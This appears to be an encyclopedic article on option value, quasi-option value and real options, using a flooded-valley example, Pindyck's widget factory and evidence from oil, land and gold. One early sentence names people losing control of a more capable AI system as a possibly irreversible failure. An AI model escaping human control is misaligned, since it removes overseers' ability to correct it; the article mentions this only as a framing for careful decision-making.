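# Option value and the economics of irreversible decisions under uncertainty

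## Irreversible choices and the value of waiting

Option value is the extra worth of keeping a choice open when acting now would close it for good and better information may arrive later. A government that floods a valley for a dam this year gives up the chance to preserve it if it learns next year that the valley was worth more unflooded. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis approves a project if its expected gains exceed its expected losses, without counting this lost chance. Economists began to include it in 1974, with papers by Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and by Claude Henry, on the development of natural areas. From the 1980s, others applied the reasoning to companies deciding when to build a factory, and it has since appeared in arguments about climate policy and genetically modified crops.

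Some failures of advanced AI, such as people losing control of a system more capable than they are, might be impossible to correct. If so, developers and governments face the dam-builder's choice between going ahead on what they know now and waiting until they know more.

### What makes a choice irreversible

A choice is irreversible, for practical purposes, if nobody can undo it later or if undoing it would cost more than it is worth. In a trivial sense every choice is irreversible, because time runs one way. Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, gives the example of someone who plays tennis for an afternoon instead of working and cannot get the afternoon back. A definition that includes tennis is too broad to help anyone decide about dams. Irreversibility in the practical sense is a matter of degree, and depends on the cost of returning to the earlier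 state. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter of its guide to cost-benefit analysis, gives the example of a primary forest that farmers clear. A secondary forest may one day grow in its place and look much the same, but with a different ecology.

*The Economic Theory of Nature Preservation* (Fisher and Krutilla, 1983) shows that one option in a decision can be much harder to reverse than the other. The steam under Yellowstone National Park could drive power stations or continue to feed the geysers. If Congress preserves the park and regrets it, it can repeal the law and allow drilling. If the power stations are built first, drawing off the hot water will in time lower the underground pressure and stop the eruptions of geysers such as Old Faithful, which no later law could restart.

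Engineers can remove a dam, but its reservoir changes the land beneath and around it. Silt builds up on the valley floor. Waterlogged banks slide when the water level drops, as Fisher and Krutilla report from the Brownlee Reservoir in Hells Canyon, in the western United States. After the dam is removed, different plants and animals settle on the altered land.

Economists who study business investment usually call a decision irreversible when it involves sunk costs, which are costs that cannot be recovered. Sunstein's examples include advertising and much ordinary equipment. A firm can resell its vehicles or computers, but for well below what it paid, so part of the price is sunk. Money in a bank account is not sunk. Building a dam is irreversible both financially and physically, since the builder cannot recover the cost of the concrete and nobody can restore the valley.

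However, irreversibility is a reason for caution only if the loss also matters. Losing a wisdom tooth is irreversible, as Sunstein notes, but few people take precautions against it.

### The ordinary test

Cost-benefit analysts usually judge a project by its net present value: expected benefits minus costs, with later amounts discounted to today. "Expected" means that each possible outcome counts in proportion to its probability. Discounting converts future sums into present ones. At an interest rate of 5%, a payment of 100 due in a year is worth about 95 now, because 95 in the bank would grow to roughly 100 by then. For a project with a benefit C₀ today and an environmental cost C₁ one period later, Mäler (2002), in *Environment, Uncertainty, and Option Values*, writes the net present value as

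C₀ − C₁ / (1 + r)

where r is the interest rate. If the result is positive, the usual advice is to go ahead.

The test's weakness is that it compares building now only with never building, as most cost-benefit studies do, according to the OECD. Often the decision can also be postponed.

### The valley example

Suppose a government can flood a valley for a dam. Flooding yields 2 in the current period, in units of, say, ten million dollars. In the next period, the flooded valley is worth either 10 more or 8 less than an intact one, with equal probability. It might be worth more because demand for electricity booms, or less because the valley turns out to have held something valuable. Fisher and Krutilla describe a real example of what could be lost, a wild relative of corn that had recently been discovered in a Mexican mountain area slated for development. The plant is perennial, so a successful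 hybrid could spare farmers from having to prepare the ground and reseed each year. They estimate that this could save around $4 billion a year in the United States alone, though they call the figure highly conjectural.

With no discounting, flooding now is worth

2 + ½(10) + ½(−8) = 3.

Now let the government wait one period, and let it learn during that period which of the two cases holds. It earns nothing in the meantime. If the news is good it floods the valley and collects 10. If the news is bad it leaves the valley alone and collects 0. Waiting is worth

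½(10) + ½(0) = 5.

The dam has a positive net present value and passes the ordinary test, and the government should still postpone it.

Waiting is worth 2 more because the government gives up a sure 2 in the first period but avoids an even chance of losing 8, which is worth 4. Bernanke (1980), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment*, applies the same rule to firms, saying they should invest only when the cost of deferring a project is greater than the expected value of the information gained by waiting. Here the cost of deferring is 2 and the information is worth 4, so the government should wait.

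The size of the good outcome does not affect this comparison. If it were 100 instead of 10, flooding now would be worth 48 and waiting would be worth 50, so the gap would still be 2. In the good case the valley is flooded under either plan, so the plans differ only in the first-period income and the avoidable loss. In this example, a larger potential payoff is therefore no reason to flood now, as long as it will still be available next period.

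Discounting could change the answer. At an interest rate of r per period, waiting is worth 5/(1 + r) and flooding now is worth 2 + 1/(1 + r), so waiting is better as long as r is below 100%. If the two periods are ten years apart, an annual rate of about 7.2% compounds to 100%, and a government using a higher rate should build at once.

The value of information is the most a decision-maker should pay to learn something before choosing. It equals the value of the best plan with the information minus the value of the best plan without it. In the example, information that arrives one period later is worth 5 − 3 = 2. A survey that settled the matter immediately would be worth 3, because the government could flood at once in the good case and collect 12, or choose not to flood in the bad case, for an average of 6 instead of 3.

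### Three conditions

Waiting is not always the better choice. Sunstein quotes Anthony Fisher's list of the conditions that give the reversible alternative extra value: future costs and benefits are uncertain, there is a prospect that time will reduce the uncertainty, and at least one of the alternatives is irreversible. In the valley example, removing any one of these conditions eliminates the extra value.

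| Version of the example | Flood now | Wait | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base example | 3 | 5 | Wait |
| Everyone knows the flooded valley will be worth 1 more | 3 | 1 | Flood now |
| Draining and restoring the valley costs nothing | 7 | 5 | Flood now |
| No news arrives | 3 | 1 | Flood now |

If there is no uncertainty, there is nothing to learn, and a delay only throws away the first period's 2.

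If restoration is free, the government can flood the valley, collect its 2, and drain it if the news is bad. Mäler makes the general point that when people can reverse a decision completely and at no cost, they can ignore the prospect of future information, because today's choice doesn't limit tomorrow's. Most real cases fall between free restoration and complete irreversibility. Suppose restoration costs c. The government pays it only in the bad case, so flooding now is worth 7 − c/2. Flooding now and waiting are worth the same when c is 4, and waiting is better when c is higher. Once c reaches 8, restoring the valley is no better than living with the loss, so the choice is effectively irreversible.

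People who argue for delay most often forget the last row. If no news arrives, a government that waits faces the same even chance of +10 or −8 next period. It will flood then, because the average is positive, and waiting will have been worth 1 instead of 3. According to the OECD chapter, delay gains nothing if nobody can resolve the ignorance. Delay also gains nothing if the news comes after the government's last chance to decide.

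Waiting is also worthwhile only if the information is accurate enough. Suppose a survey gives the right answer with probability q, whichever case holds. Flooding only after a favourable report is then worth ½[10q − 8(1 − q)], or 9q − 4. This exceeds the 3 from flooding now only if q is above 7/9, or about 78%. A survey that is right 70% of the time is informative but not worth waiting for.

Information is valuable because it can change the decision. In an OECD example, a planner must choose between keeping a forest and converting it to farmland. If the planner waits to learn the forest's value, converting it then yields 140, while keeping it yields 320 if the forest proves very valuable and 60 if it proves less valuable. The planner would therefore keep the forest in the first case and convert it in the second. If conversion yielded more in both cases, the planner would have no use for the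 information.

The valley example assumes that information arrives with time, whether or not anyone builds the dam. Fisher and Krutilla defend the same assumption for wild species, arguing that people discover a plant's medical uses through research, not by clearing its habitat. They accept that the conclusion can change when some development is the only way to get the information.

### Other meanings of "option value"

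The term had an earlier use in economics. Weisbrod (1964), in *Collective-Consumption Services of Individual-Consumption Goods*, argued that some goods people buy individually, such as park visits, also have features of a public good. People who may never visit a park can still value being able to. A private owner who relies on ticket sales earns nothing from these people and may close a park that society would be better off keeping. This is a case for subsidy. Sunstein notes that American federal law requires officials to count this kind of option value when they assess damage to natural resources.

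Later economists defined the idea more narrowly. Suppose a visit to Yellowstone would be worth $100 to someone who has an even chance of ever wanting to go. The park's expected value to that person is $50, but they might agree to pay $55 today to keep it available. Mäler calls the $55 the option price and the $5 difference the option value. He shows that option value can be positive or negative, depending on how strongly the person dislikes risk and how the value of a visit varies with income. It is positive in the case he thinks closest to Weisbrod's, where people are unsure of their future tastes and those tastes are unrelated to income. Fisher and Krutilla add that preservation also brings risks, such as the floods or power failures that a dam would have prevented, so the net option value of preserving a wilderness could be negative.

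Weisbrod's option value and the value of waiting can apply to the same park, but they measure different things. The refined version of Weisbrod's idea depends entirely on risk aversion and does not require anyone to learn anything. The valley example uses plain averages, as a decision-maker indifferent to risk would, and waiting is the better choice because of what the government learns. The value of waiting has two exact versions, quasi-option value in environmental economics and real option value in investment theory.

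Financial options are a closer comparison. A standard call option gives its holder the right, but not the duty, to buy an asset at a set price before a set date, such as a share at $50 within six months. The government that has not yet flooded its valley is in a similar position because it can go ahead next period, and will do so only if the news is good. But a traded option is a contract sold at a market price, and nobody sold the government its right to wait. Mäler points out that many natural resources also lack markets in which people could pool or share the risk. An analyst valuing the option to wait usually has no price to look up and has to work from estimates, like the 10, the 8 and the even chance in the valley example.

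## Quasi-option value in environmental economics

Quasi-option value is the value of expected learning, given that the planner does not take the irreversible step now. In the valley example, a government that leaves the valley intact for one period can expect 5 if it will receive new information and 1 if it won't, so the quasi-option value is 4. Environmental economists use quasi-option value to correct cost-benefit calculations that leave out future information.

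### The results of 1974

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, began with the economist Allen Kneese's complaint that the studies of pollution damage he had reviewed "treated a stochastic or probabilistic phenomenon as being deterministic". Arrow and Fisher examined the irreversible development of a tract of wild land. Their planner decides how much of the tract to develop in each of two periods and learns more about the benefits of preservation in between. They showed that a planner who allows for this learning attaches an extra value to preservation, which they named quasi-option value.

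Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, used the example of choosing whether to preserve public forests or destroy them for a ring motorway around Paris. He proved that planners who replace uncertain quantities with their averages choose the irreversible option more often than they should. The prospect of learning favours keeping an irreversible choice open, which is called the irreversibility effect. Rauchs and Willinger (1996), in *Experimental Evidence on the Irreversibility Effect*, tested whether people behave this way when they expect more information before a later choice, and reported strong support for Henry's result.

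In the valley example, a planner who considers only the average of the two possible outcomes, a gain of 1, builds the dam. The average is correct, but this planner ignores that the government will know next period which outcome it faces and can leave the valley alone if the news is bad.

Both results hold for a risk-neutral planner, who values a gamble at its average payoff. Neither result rules out development. Arrow and Fisher argued that irreversibility reduces a project's benefits, and that the planner should then weigh the reduced benefits against the costs as usual.

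### The two-period model

Fisher and Hanemann's *Option Value* (1989) sets out the argument in notation that Hanemann had introduced a few years earlier. The planner develops a share d₁ of the land in the first period and a further share d₂ in the second. Neither share can be negative, so total development cannot fall. The first-period benefits, B₁(d₁), are known. The second-period benefits, B₂(d₁ + d₂, θ), depend on the total area developed and on θ, which represents what the planner does not yet know. Both functions include the benefits of development and any remaining benefits of preservation.

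Fisher and Hanemann also assume that benefits change in proportion to the area developed, so the best choice is always to develop everything or nothing. As in the valley example, they assume that the planner learns θ between the periods however much land is developed.

Let V* be the expected total for a planner who will learn nothing, and V̂ ("V-hat") the expected total for one who will learn θ. E stands for a probability-weighted average. If the planner develops everything now, no decision remains for the news to affect, and the two totals are equal:

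V*(1) = V̂(1) = B₁(1) + E[B₂(1, θ)]

If the planner preserves everything now, they differ:

V*(0) = B₁(0) + max{E[B₂(0, θ)], E[B₂(1, θ)]}

V̂(0) = B₁(0) + E[max{B₂(0, θ), B₂(1, θ)}]

Without news, the planner has to pick whichever option is better on average. With news, the planner picks the better option in each case, and the average is over those best results. Quasi-option value is the difference:

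QOV = V̂(0) − V*(0)

For the valley, B₁(1) is 2, B₁(0) is 0, and second-period benefits are measured relative to an intact valley.

| First-period choice | No news expected | News expected |
|---|---|---|
| Flood now | V*(1) = 3 | V̂(1) = 3 |
| Leave intact | V*(0) = 1 | V̂(0) = 5 |

The second row gives a quasi-option value of 5 − 1 = 4.

### The corrected decision rule

A planner who ignores the news floods the valley if V*(1) is greater than V*(0). The correct rule is to flood now only if

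V*(1) − V*(0) > QOV

In this example, flooding now yields 3 − 1 = 2 more than postponing without learning. This gain equals the first period's income, because without new information the government would flood the valley next period anyway. The gain is less than 4, so the government should wait.

*Quasi-Option Value: Some Misconceptions Dispelled* (Fisher and Hanemann, 1985) describes the correction as a shadow tax on development. Suppose an official who ignores future information faces a notional tax of 4 for flooding the valley in the first period. Flooding is then worth −1 to the official and postponing is worth 1, so the official postpones. The difference of 2 is the same as in a calculation that accounts for future information, where postponing is worth 5 and flooding is worth 3.

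Flooding now can be right even when quasi-option value is positive. If the dam earned 5 in the first period instead of 2, flooding now would be worth 6 and waiting would still be worth 5. Quasi-option value would remain 4, but the gain from flooding now would be 5, enough to pay the tax. Fisher and Hanemann wrote their 1985 note to answer the economist A. Myrick Freeman, who had argued that quasi-option value need not be positive. They replied that he had confused quasi-option value with the net benefit of preservation, which is −1 in this version of the example.

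Comparing quasi-option value with an ordinary net present value is also a mistake because, as Traeger (2013) points out in *What's the Option?*, the ordinary test leaves out the possibility of building later even without news. In the valley example, that possibility is worth 1. If the dam earned 3.5 in the first period, its net present value would be 4.5, which is more than the quasi-option value of 4, but waiting would still be better because it is worth 5. Under Traeger's corrected rule, net present value must exceed the sum of the two values, 4 + 1 = 5, to justify building now. Real option value, the related concept in investment theory, measures the net gain from being able to wait, which is 2 in the original example.

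### Why it is never negative

A planner who receives news can always ignore it and do what an uninformed planner would have done. In the all-or-nothing case, free news therefore cannot lower the expected value of leaving the land intact. This is an instance of Jensen's inequality, which implies that the average of the larger of two uncertain amounts is at least as large as the larger of their averages. Because news can raise the value of preserving but does not change the value of full development, it can turn a decision to develop into a decision to wait, but never the reverse.

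Quasi-option value is zero if no possible news would change the second-period decision. Otherwise, when there is one good and one bad outcome, as in the valley, it equals the expected gain (the chance of the good outcome times the gain) or the expected loss (the chance of the bad outcome times the loss), whichever is smaller. In the valley, the expected gain is 5 and the expected loss is 4. Without news, the government would flood the valley next period, so the value of the news is the expected loss of 4 that it prevents. If the possible loss were 12, the government would leave the valley alone without news, and the value of the news would be the expected gain of 5 that it allows. For a given gain and loss, quasi-option value is highest when the expected gain equals the expected loss, so that without news the government would be indifferent between flooding the valley and leaving it alone.

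The prospect of research can justify preservation now even if the research is unlikely to favour it. Graham-Tomasi (1993), in *Quasi-Option Value*, applies the argument to tropical rainforests, whose value as ecosystems is much less well known than the value of their timber. He argues that the prospect of better research should lead to more conservation now, even though the research may find that the forests are less valuable than people believe, because the owner could still cut them down then.

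None of this depends on risk aversion, but Fisher and Hanemann note that the benefits could also be measured in utility, or satisfaction. The same formulas would then apply to a planner who dislikes risk, though with different numbers.

### How it differs from the value of information

Quasi-option value is easy to confuse with the value of information in the whole problem. In the valley example, the quasi-option value is 4, while the value of information in the whole problem is 2.

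The reason for the gap is that quasi-option value assumes the government leaves the valley intact in both cases. An uninformed government would not do that, because it can earn 3 by flooding now and only 1 by postponing. Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, concluded that the two quantities are distinct, but that one bounds the other. As his paper with Fisher shows, the value of information is the lower limit:

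- If the planner would preserve the land with or without news, the two are equal.
- If news changes the first-period decision from development to preservation, as in the valley, quasi-option value is larger.
- If the planner would develop now in either case, the information is worth nothing, while quasi-option value can still be positive. This happens when the dam earns 5 in the first period.

Published figures for quasi-option value are not always comparable because some authors use the term differently. The OECD chapter defines it as the expected value of waiting minus the value of the better immediate commitment, either developing now or preserving forever. By that definition, the valley's quasi-option value is 2.

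### Partial development

Real planners can often develop part of a site. Hanemann found that some of these conclusions need changing when the planner can choose any level of development between none and all. One difficulty is that quasi-option value may no longer be a single number.

Suppose the government can flood any share d of the valley, and first-period income is 8d − 8d². Income rises to 2 when half the valley is flooded and then falls, perhaps because each additional field lost is more valuable. The second-period values are the same as before, multiplied by d. A government that expects no news floods half the valley to maximize first-period income. A government that expects news also counts the even chance of being stuck with a loss of 8 on each unit flooded, an expected cost of 4 per unit, so it floods only a quarter of the valley.

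A tax of 4 per unit would still lead the first government to the right decision. But the value of learning is 4 if the valley is intact, 3 if a quarter is under water and 2 if half is. In the all-or-nothing version, the tax equalled the value of learning with the valley intact, so there was no need to specify which of them "quasi-option value" meant.

Graham-Tomasi (1985), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Irreversible Investments*, proposed separate names, keeping "quasi-option value" for the change in net benefits and calling the correction a "quasi-option tax". He reported that Hanemann had concluded from this distinction that the concept was not well defined, but argued that both quantities are useful even though they coincide only in a special case. He also proved that when each extra unit of development or preservation brings a smaller benefit than the last, a planner who expects full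 information develops no more in the first period than one who expects none, and usually less. This result may not hold for some other benefit functions, and Larry Epstein derived a condition in 1980 for telling when it does.

### Estimates

In a 1989 paper, Fisher and Hanemann worked through an estimate for the wild perennial corn from Mexico. They started with simplified supply and demand curves for American corn, based on earlier statistical work. With existing seed, the supply curve starts at about $1.97 a bushel. They assumed that a perennial hybrid could at best lower this to $1.25, which would be worth $6.82 billion a year to farmers and consumers together. They gave preserving the habitat a 25% chance of producing any benefit. For developing the land, they assumed a maximum benefit of $7 billion and a 90% chance of a positive benefit.

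| | Billions of dollars a year |
|---|---|
| Expected future benefit of preservation | 0.763 |
| Expected future benefit of development | 3.111 |
| Quasi-option value | 0.328 |

Development has about four times the expected future benefit of preservation, but the planner should develop now only if doing so brings at least $328 million more in current benefits. A planner who ignored the prospect of learning would develop now if current benefits were higher by any amount.

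The corn market in the example is real, but the probabilities and the benefits of development are assumptions. Fisher and Hanemann also admit to "cheating", since they already knew the plant existed. They suggest reading the result as an estimate for 1976, the year before the plant was discovered.

Albers, Fisher and Hanemann (1996), in *Valuation and management of tropical forests*, applied the method to Khao Yai National Park in Thailand. They divided the area into four plots and considered three uses for each plot in each of three 12-year periods: preservation, small-scale farming and gathering, and permanent conversion to agriculture or eucalyptus plantations. The future value of preservation depended on tourism and on whether the park kept a viable population of elephants. Quasi-option value was only 1.6% of the site's total value. But a plan based on averages protected half as much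 land as the plan that included quasi-option value, because it converted one more plot. Such a small value changed the decision because the choice for that plot was close.

*Forest Conservation in Costa Rica*, by Bulte, van Soest and colleagues, found that uncertainty about the future benefits of primary forest substantially strengthened the case for keeping it. According to the OECD chapter, however, this uncertainty mattered considerably less than more conventional questions, such as how to count the forest's benefits to the rest of the world and how fast its value will rise as forests become scarcer.

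Surveys offer another approach. The OECD chapter describes a survey of 158 people about improving the water quality of Clear Lake, Iowa. It estimated how much less people would pay for an immediate improvement because they would lose the chance to spend a year learning whether it was worthwhile. This "commitment cost" was more than 75% of their average willingness to pay, though the sample was small.

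Estimates of quasi-option value are rare, partly because they require probabilities for outcomes that nobody has studied and a forecast of what people will learn. There is also little reason to make them, because an analyst must first find the best plan that allows for learning, and by then already knows what to decide. Freeman made this point, and Fisher and Hanemann agreed, despite their other dispute with him.

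For the same reason, quasi-option value does not belong in a list of a forest's benefits alongside timber and tourism. An analyst who has already allowed for learning and then adds quasi-option value counts the value of learning twice. If the dam earns 5 in the first period, flooding now is worth 6 and waiting is worth 5. Adding the quasi-option value of 4 to the value of waiting would raise it to 9, and the government would wrongly postpone the dam.

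## Real options and the decision to invest

A real option is the freedom to make an investment, such as building a factory or opening a mine, whenever the owner chooses. Real option value is the worth of that freedom minus the worth of a now-or-never choice. In the valley example, it is 5 − 3 = 2.

*Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* (Pindyck, 1990) gives the example of a factory that costs $800 to build and makes one widget a year forever. A widget sells for $100 now. Next year the price will move to $150 or $50, with equal probability, and stay there. At an interest rate of 10%, the factory is worth $1,100 today, so its net present value is $300. But a company that waits a year, and builds only if the price rises, can expect $386 in today's money. The real option value is the difference, $86.

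A company that builds now uses up its option, worth $386. Pindyck counts this as part of the cost, bringing the full cost to $1,186, more than the factory is worth. Building at once would make sense only if construction cost less than about $642, so that the factory was worth at least 1.7 times its cost. Hedging doesn't change this. The company could remove its risk by selling widgets in advance at their expected price, but the factory would still be worth $300 net if built today and $386 if postponed.

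### The investment threshold

In both examples, a single piece of news removes all the uncertainty. In *The Value of Waiting to Invest* (working paper 1982, journal publication 1986), McDonald and Siegel studied a project whose value never stops changing. Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck made the model widely known with their 1994 book *Investment under Uncertainty*.

In this model, a company can pay a sunk cost I at any time and receive a project worth V. It knows what V is today but not what it will be later. V follows a random path that mathematicians call geometric Brownian motion:

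dV = αV dt + σV dz

In each short interval, dt, the value grows at an expected rate α and also receives a random percentage shock, independent of earlier shocks. The volatility, σ, is roughly the standard deviation of the percentage change over a year. Because the shocks accumulate, the company can predict next year's value more accurately than the value in ten years.

An investor who waits gives up the income that a finished project would earn. The payout rate, δ, is a year's income as a share of the project's value. In Pindyck's example of an apartment building, the income is the net rent, which goes to the building's owner and not to someone who only holds the right to build. The dam's first-period income of 2 plays the same role in the valley example.

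The company should invest as soon as V reaches a threshold, V*:

V* = I × b / (b − 1)

where, with r as the interest rate,

b = ½ − (r − δ)/σ² + √{[(r − δ)/σ² − ½]² + 2r/σ²}

As long as the payout rate is positive, b is greater than 1 and the threshold is higher than the cost.

The formula for V* balances a larger gain against a longer wait. Suppose the project costs 100 and is worth 100 today, and that b is 2. The company picks a target value at which it will invest. It will then gain the target minus 100, but only later, if at all. McDonald and Siegel show that the company should therefore multiply the gain by (100/target)ᵇ. A target of 150 is worth 50 × (100/150)², or about 22. A target of 200 is worth 100 × ¼ = 25, and a target of 300 is worth about 22 again. The best target is 200, as the formula also gives, so the right to invest is worth 25 even though the project's net present value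 is zero.

If the interest and payout rates are both 4%, the formula simplifies to b = ½ + √(¼ + 0.08/σ²). At a volatility of 20%, σ² is 0.04, so the square root is 1.5 and b is 2. The table gives the threshold as a multiple of the cost, with the interest rate at 4% throughout.

| Volatility | b (4% payout) | Threshold, 4% payout | Threshold, 8% payout |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.37 | 1.4 | 1.1 |
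| 20% | 2.00 | 2.0 | 1.4 |
| 40% | 1.37 | 3.7 | 2.3 |

These volatilities are realistic. McDonald and Siegel put the American stock market's volatility at about 20% a year, and Pindyck considers 20% or 30% conservative for many projects. As a rule of thumb, a company with no better information should wait until a project is worth about twice its cost. McDonald and Siegel found that this rule is exactly right when the project's value has no expected growth and σ² equals the interest rate.

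A company that waits until a project is worth twice its cost may never invest. In the 4% case with no expected growth, a project now worth its cost has only an even chance of ever doubling in value, so half the time the company never invests. However, investing somewhat too early loses little. If the project costs 100 and is worth 150, investing yields 50 and the option is worth about 56, so the company loses about 6 by investing then. At a value of 100, it loses 25.

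### What changes the threshold

Higher volatility makes the right to invest more valuable but makes firms less likely to invest. Pindyck uses this to explain what oil companies did in the mid-1980s, when oil prices fell but uncertainty about future prices rose. The companies paid more than ever for offshore leases, which are options to drill, while spending less on developing them.

The higher the payout rate, the more income the company gives up by waiting, and the sooner it should invest. If the rate were zero, the company would never invest, because it would lose no income by waiting. If the rate were extremely high, the choice would effectively be between investing now and never investing, and the ordinary net present value test would apply.

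A higher interest rate can raise or lower the investment threshold. Suppose volatility is 20% and the interest rate doubles from 4% to 8%. If the payout rate stays at 4%, as in Pindyck's version, the threshold rises from 2 to 2.8 times the cost, because postponing the expense saves more interest. McDonald and Siegel instead keep the project's expected growth constant. The payout rate then rises with the interest rate, so waiting means giving up more income, and the threshold falls to 1.6 times the cost.

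The opportunity might also disappear. In McDonald and Siegel's version of the model, the project's value can suddenly collapse to zero, for example because another innovator launches a cheaper version of the product. A 4% yearly chance of collapse has the same effect as adding 4 percentage points to the interest rate, so it also lowers the threshold from 2 to 1.6.

If the construction cost is uncertain too, the company should invest when the ratio of value to cost is high enough. The value of waiting then depends on how volatile this ratio is. If costs and values tend to rise and fall together, the ratio may be steadier than either of them, which weakens the case for waiting.

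The model is harder to apply to a new kind of product, because Pindyck's main derivation assumes that investors can trade an asset whose price moves exactly in step with the project's value. That is plausible for a copper mine but less so for a product unlike any existing one. Without such an asset, the analyst can still use the formula by supplying a discount rate, but Pindyck notes that theory gives no way to determine the correct rate.

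### The bad news principle

The size of the good outcome does not matter in the valley example. Bernanke generalized this in the 1983 journal version of his paper. *More on Bernanke's "Bad News Principle"* (Maoz, 2004) restates his principle: for a given current return, a firm's willingness to invest now depends only on how bad the possible bad news is.

Suppose the dam earns y in the first period, and the flooded valley is then worth G more with probability p, or L less with probability 1 − p.

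Flood now: y + pG − (1 − p)L

Wait: pG

Gain from waiting: (1 − p)L − y

The result is the expected loss avoided (½ × 8 = 4) minus the benefit forgone (2), which equals 2. It does not depend on the good outcome, G.

The widget factory gives the same result with discounting. By waiting a year, the company gives up $100 from the first widget. If the price rises, it builds anyway, and paying the $800 a year later saves about $73 in today's money. If the price falls, it doesn't build, which saves $800 and forgoes sales worth $500, for a gain of $300. The overall gain from waiting is the average of $73 and $300, minus the $100, or about $86. The high price of $150 doesn't enter this calculation, so the gain would still be $86 if the price could rise to $1,500.

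Net present value can therefore be a poor guide to timing. Bernanke points out that a company may be right to make an investment with a small positive value immediately while deferring one with an enormous value. If the dam earned 5 in the first period and the good outcome were only 1, flooding now would be worth 1.5 and waiting would be worth 0.5, so the government should build now. In the original example, the government should wait even if a good outcome of 100 raises the net present value of flooding now to 48.

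Maoz shows that the principle holds in the threshold model, which may seem to contradict it because higher volatility makes both good and bad news more extreme. He considers a company that can invest now or wait until its potential profit rises by one step. Both plans earn the same profits from then on. Investing now also earns the profits before then, while waiting lowers the present value of the cost. Profits above the current level don't affect the comparison, so a price cap or tax that applies only to profits above the company's investment threshold makes the project less valuable without changing the profit level at which the company should invest.

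The principle depends on the good outcome still being available after the delay. Suppose the government would lose a tenth of it by waiting one period. If the good outcome is worth 10, waiting is worth 4.5 and flooding now is worth 3, so waiting is still better. If the good outcome is worth 100, waiting is worth 45 and flooding now is worth 48. A large payoff is a reason to hurry if waiting puts part of it at risk, as it often does when there are rivals.

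Bernanke wanted to explain why business investment rises and falls so sharply. In one of his examples, energy exporters form a cartel that may or may not last. Firms in an importing country can buy energy-using or energy-saving equipment, but cannot convert one kind into the other. Investment can collapse while they wait to find out which kind they need, even if buying equipment looks better than holding on to their resources. This does not require firms to be risk-averse.

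### Two option values and one decision

In the valley example, the real option value is 2 and the quasi-option value is 4. Economists disagreed for some years about whether the two concepts were the same. Fisher (1997) argued in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* that they were formally equivalent. If so, environmental economists could use results from the much larger literature on investment.

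Fisher compared the best plan with news to the best plan without it, and cancelled the terms he took to be common to both. Those terms don't cancel in the valley example. With news, the best plan is to wait, which is worth 5. Without news, the best plan is to flood now, which is worth 3, so the difference is 2. Quasi-option value is instead the difference between waiting with news, worth 5, and waiting without news, worth 1, so it is 4.

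The economists Mensink and Requate pointed out the difference in 2005. As Traeger reports, they showed that real option value equals quasi-option value plus the net gain from postponing the project without learning anything. In the valley, that gain is 1 − 3 = −2, so the real option value is 4 − 2 = 2. Fisher conceded the point the same year, according to *Dixit-Pindyck and Arrow-Fisher-Hanemann-Henry Option Concepts in a Finance Framework* (2015).

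*On option values in environmental and resource economics* (Traeger, 2014) describes real option value as the net value of preserving the land if the planner will learn. Real option value responds differently from quasi-option value when the example changes.

| Version of the valley example | Flood now | Wait for news | Quasi-option value | Real option value | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
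| Base example | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | Wait |
| Dam earns 5 in the first period | 6 | 5 | 4 | 0 | Flood now |
| Possible loss is 20 instead of 8 | −3 | 5 | 5 | 5 | Wait |

In the last version, the government would not build now or later without news. Both measures then compare waiting for news with leaving the valley alone, so they are equal.

Used correctly, quasi-option value and real option value lead to the same decision because both are ways to test whether waiting for news is worth more than flooding now. Under the quasi-option rule, the government compares quasi-option value with how much more it would gain by flooding now than by postponing without news. With real option value, it waits if the value is positive and applies the ordinary net present value test if the value is zero.

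A government could still go wrong by subtracting the real option value from the net present value. In the base example, this would give 3 − 2 = 1, and the dam would seem to pass. But the real option value of 2 already has the 3 from flooding now subtracted from it. The government should instead compare the net present value of 3 with the full value of being able to wait, which is 5. In the widget example, the full value is $386, and the real option value is $86.

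The 2015 finance paper recommends real option value for practical work. It objects, among other things, that quasi-option value ignores current benefits. If the dam earned 3 in the first period instead of 2, the real option value would fall from 2 to 1, while the quasi-option value would stay at 4. For the widget factory with every amount doubled, the paper calculates a real option value of 173 and a quasi-option value of 227. Traeger agrees that real option value gives the simpler rule, but thinks quasi-option value is more informative about the trade-off, because it separates what the planner gains by learning from what the planner loses by postponement itself.

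### Evidence from oil, land and gold

Oil drilling is a good test of the theory because the cost of a well is sunk, a company can often drill later instead, and the prices of options on oil futures show how much traders expect the oil price to move. Kellogg (2014), in *The Effect of Uncertainty on Investment*, used a model of when firms should drill to compare drilling in Texas with the expected volatility of oil prices. Drilling responded to changes in volatility by about as much as the theory predicts. Kellogg also estimated that a firm that ignored these changes would lose a significant amount of money. Volatility implied by option prices explained drilling better than volatility calculated from past oil prices, which suggests that firms were looking ahead.

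The size of the response is the most persuasive part of this evidence because it matches what the option model predicts. Firms might also invest less in uncertain times because their managers dislike risk or their banks lend less, but there is no particular reason to expect those effects to be the same size.

Dossani and Elder (2024), in *Uncertainty and investment*, studied the period since 2012, when horizontal drilling and hydraulic fracturing became widespread in the United States. Their weekly counts of oil rigs let them make weaker assumptions about cause and effect than monthly data would require. They too found that greater uncertainty about oil prices significantly reduces drilling.

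Copper mining is an exception. Greater uncertainty has encouraged investment in it and lowered the copper price at which companies go ahead with many mines. A mine takes years to build, so a company that waits for a high price may miss it.

Land prices also provide evidence, since an undeveloped plot includes an option to build. Quigg (1993), in *Empirical Testing of Real Option-Pricing Models*, used a large sample of market prices to test whether buyers pay for this option. The option model helped predict prices even after accounting for what each plot would be worth if its owner built at once. Buyers paid an average premium of 6% for being able to wait. The prices also implied that the values of individual commercial properties had volatilities of 18% to 28% a year, close to the 20% at which the investment threshold is twice the cost.

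The premium shrinks as a project approaches its threshold, so it can be as small as 6% even under a rule of waiting until a building is worth twice its cost. In the 4% case with 20% volatility, the option to build is worth 64 when the building would cost 100 and be worth 160. Building at once would yield 60, so the premium is 4, which is 6% of the option's value or 7% of the gain from building at once.

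The owner of a gold mine can repeatedly close it when the price of gold falls and reopen it when the price rises. Because closing and reopening both cost money, the owner should keep a working mine open through small losses, in case the price recovers, and keep a closed mine shut until the price is well above the cost of production. Economists call this delayed response hysteresis.

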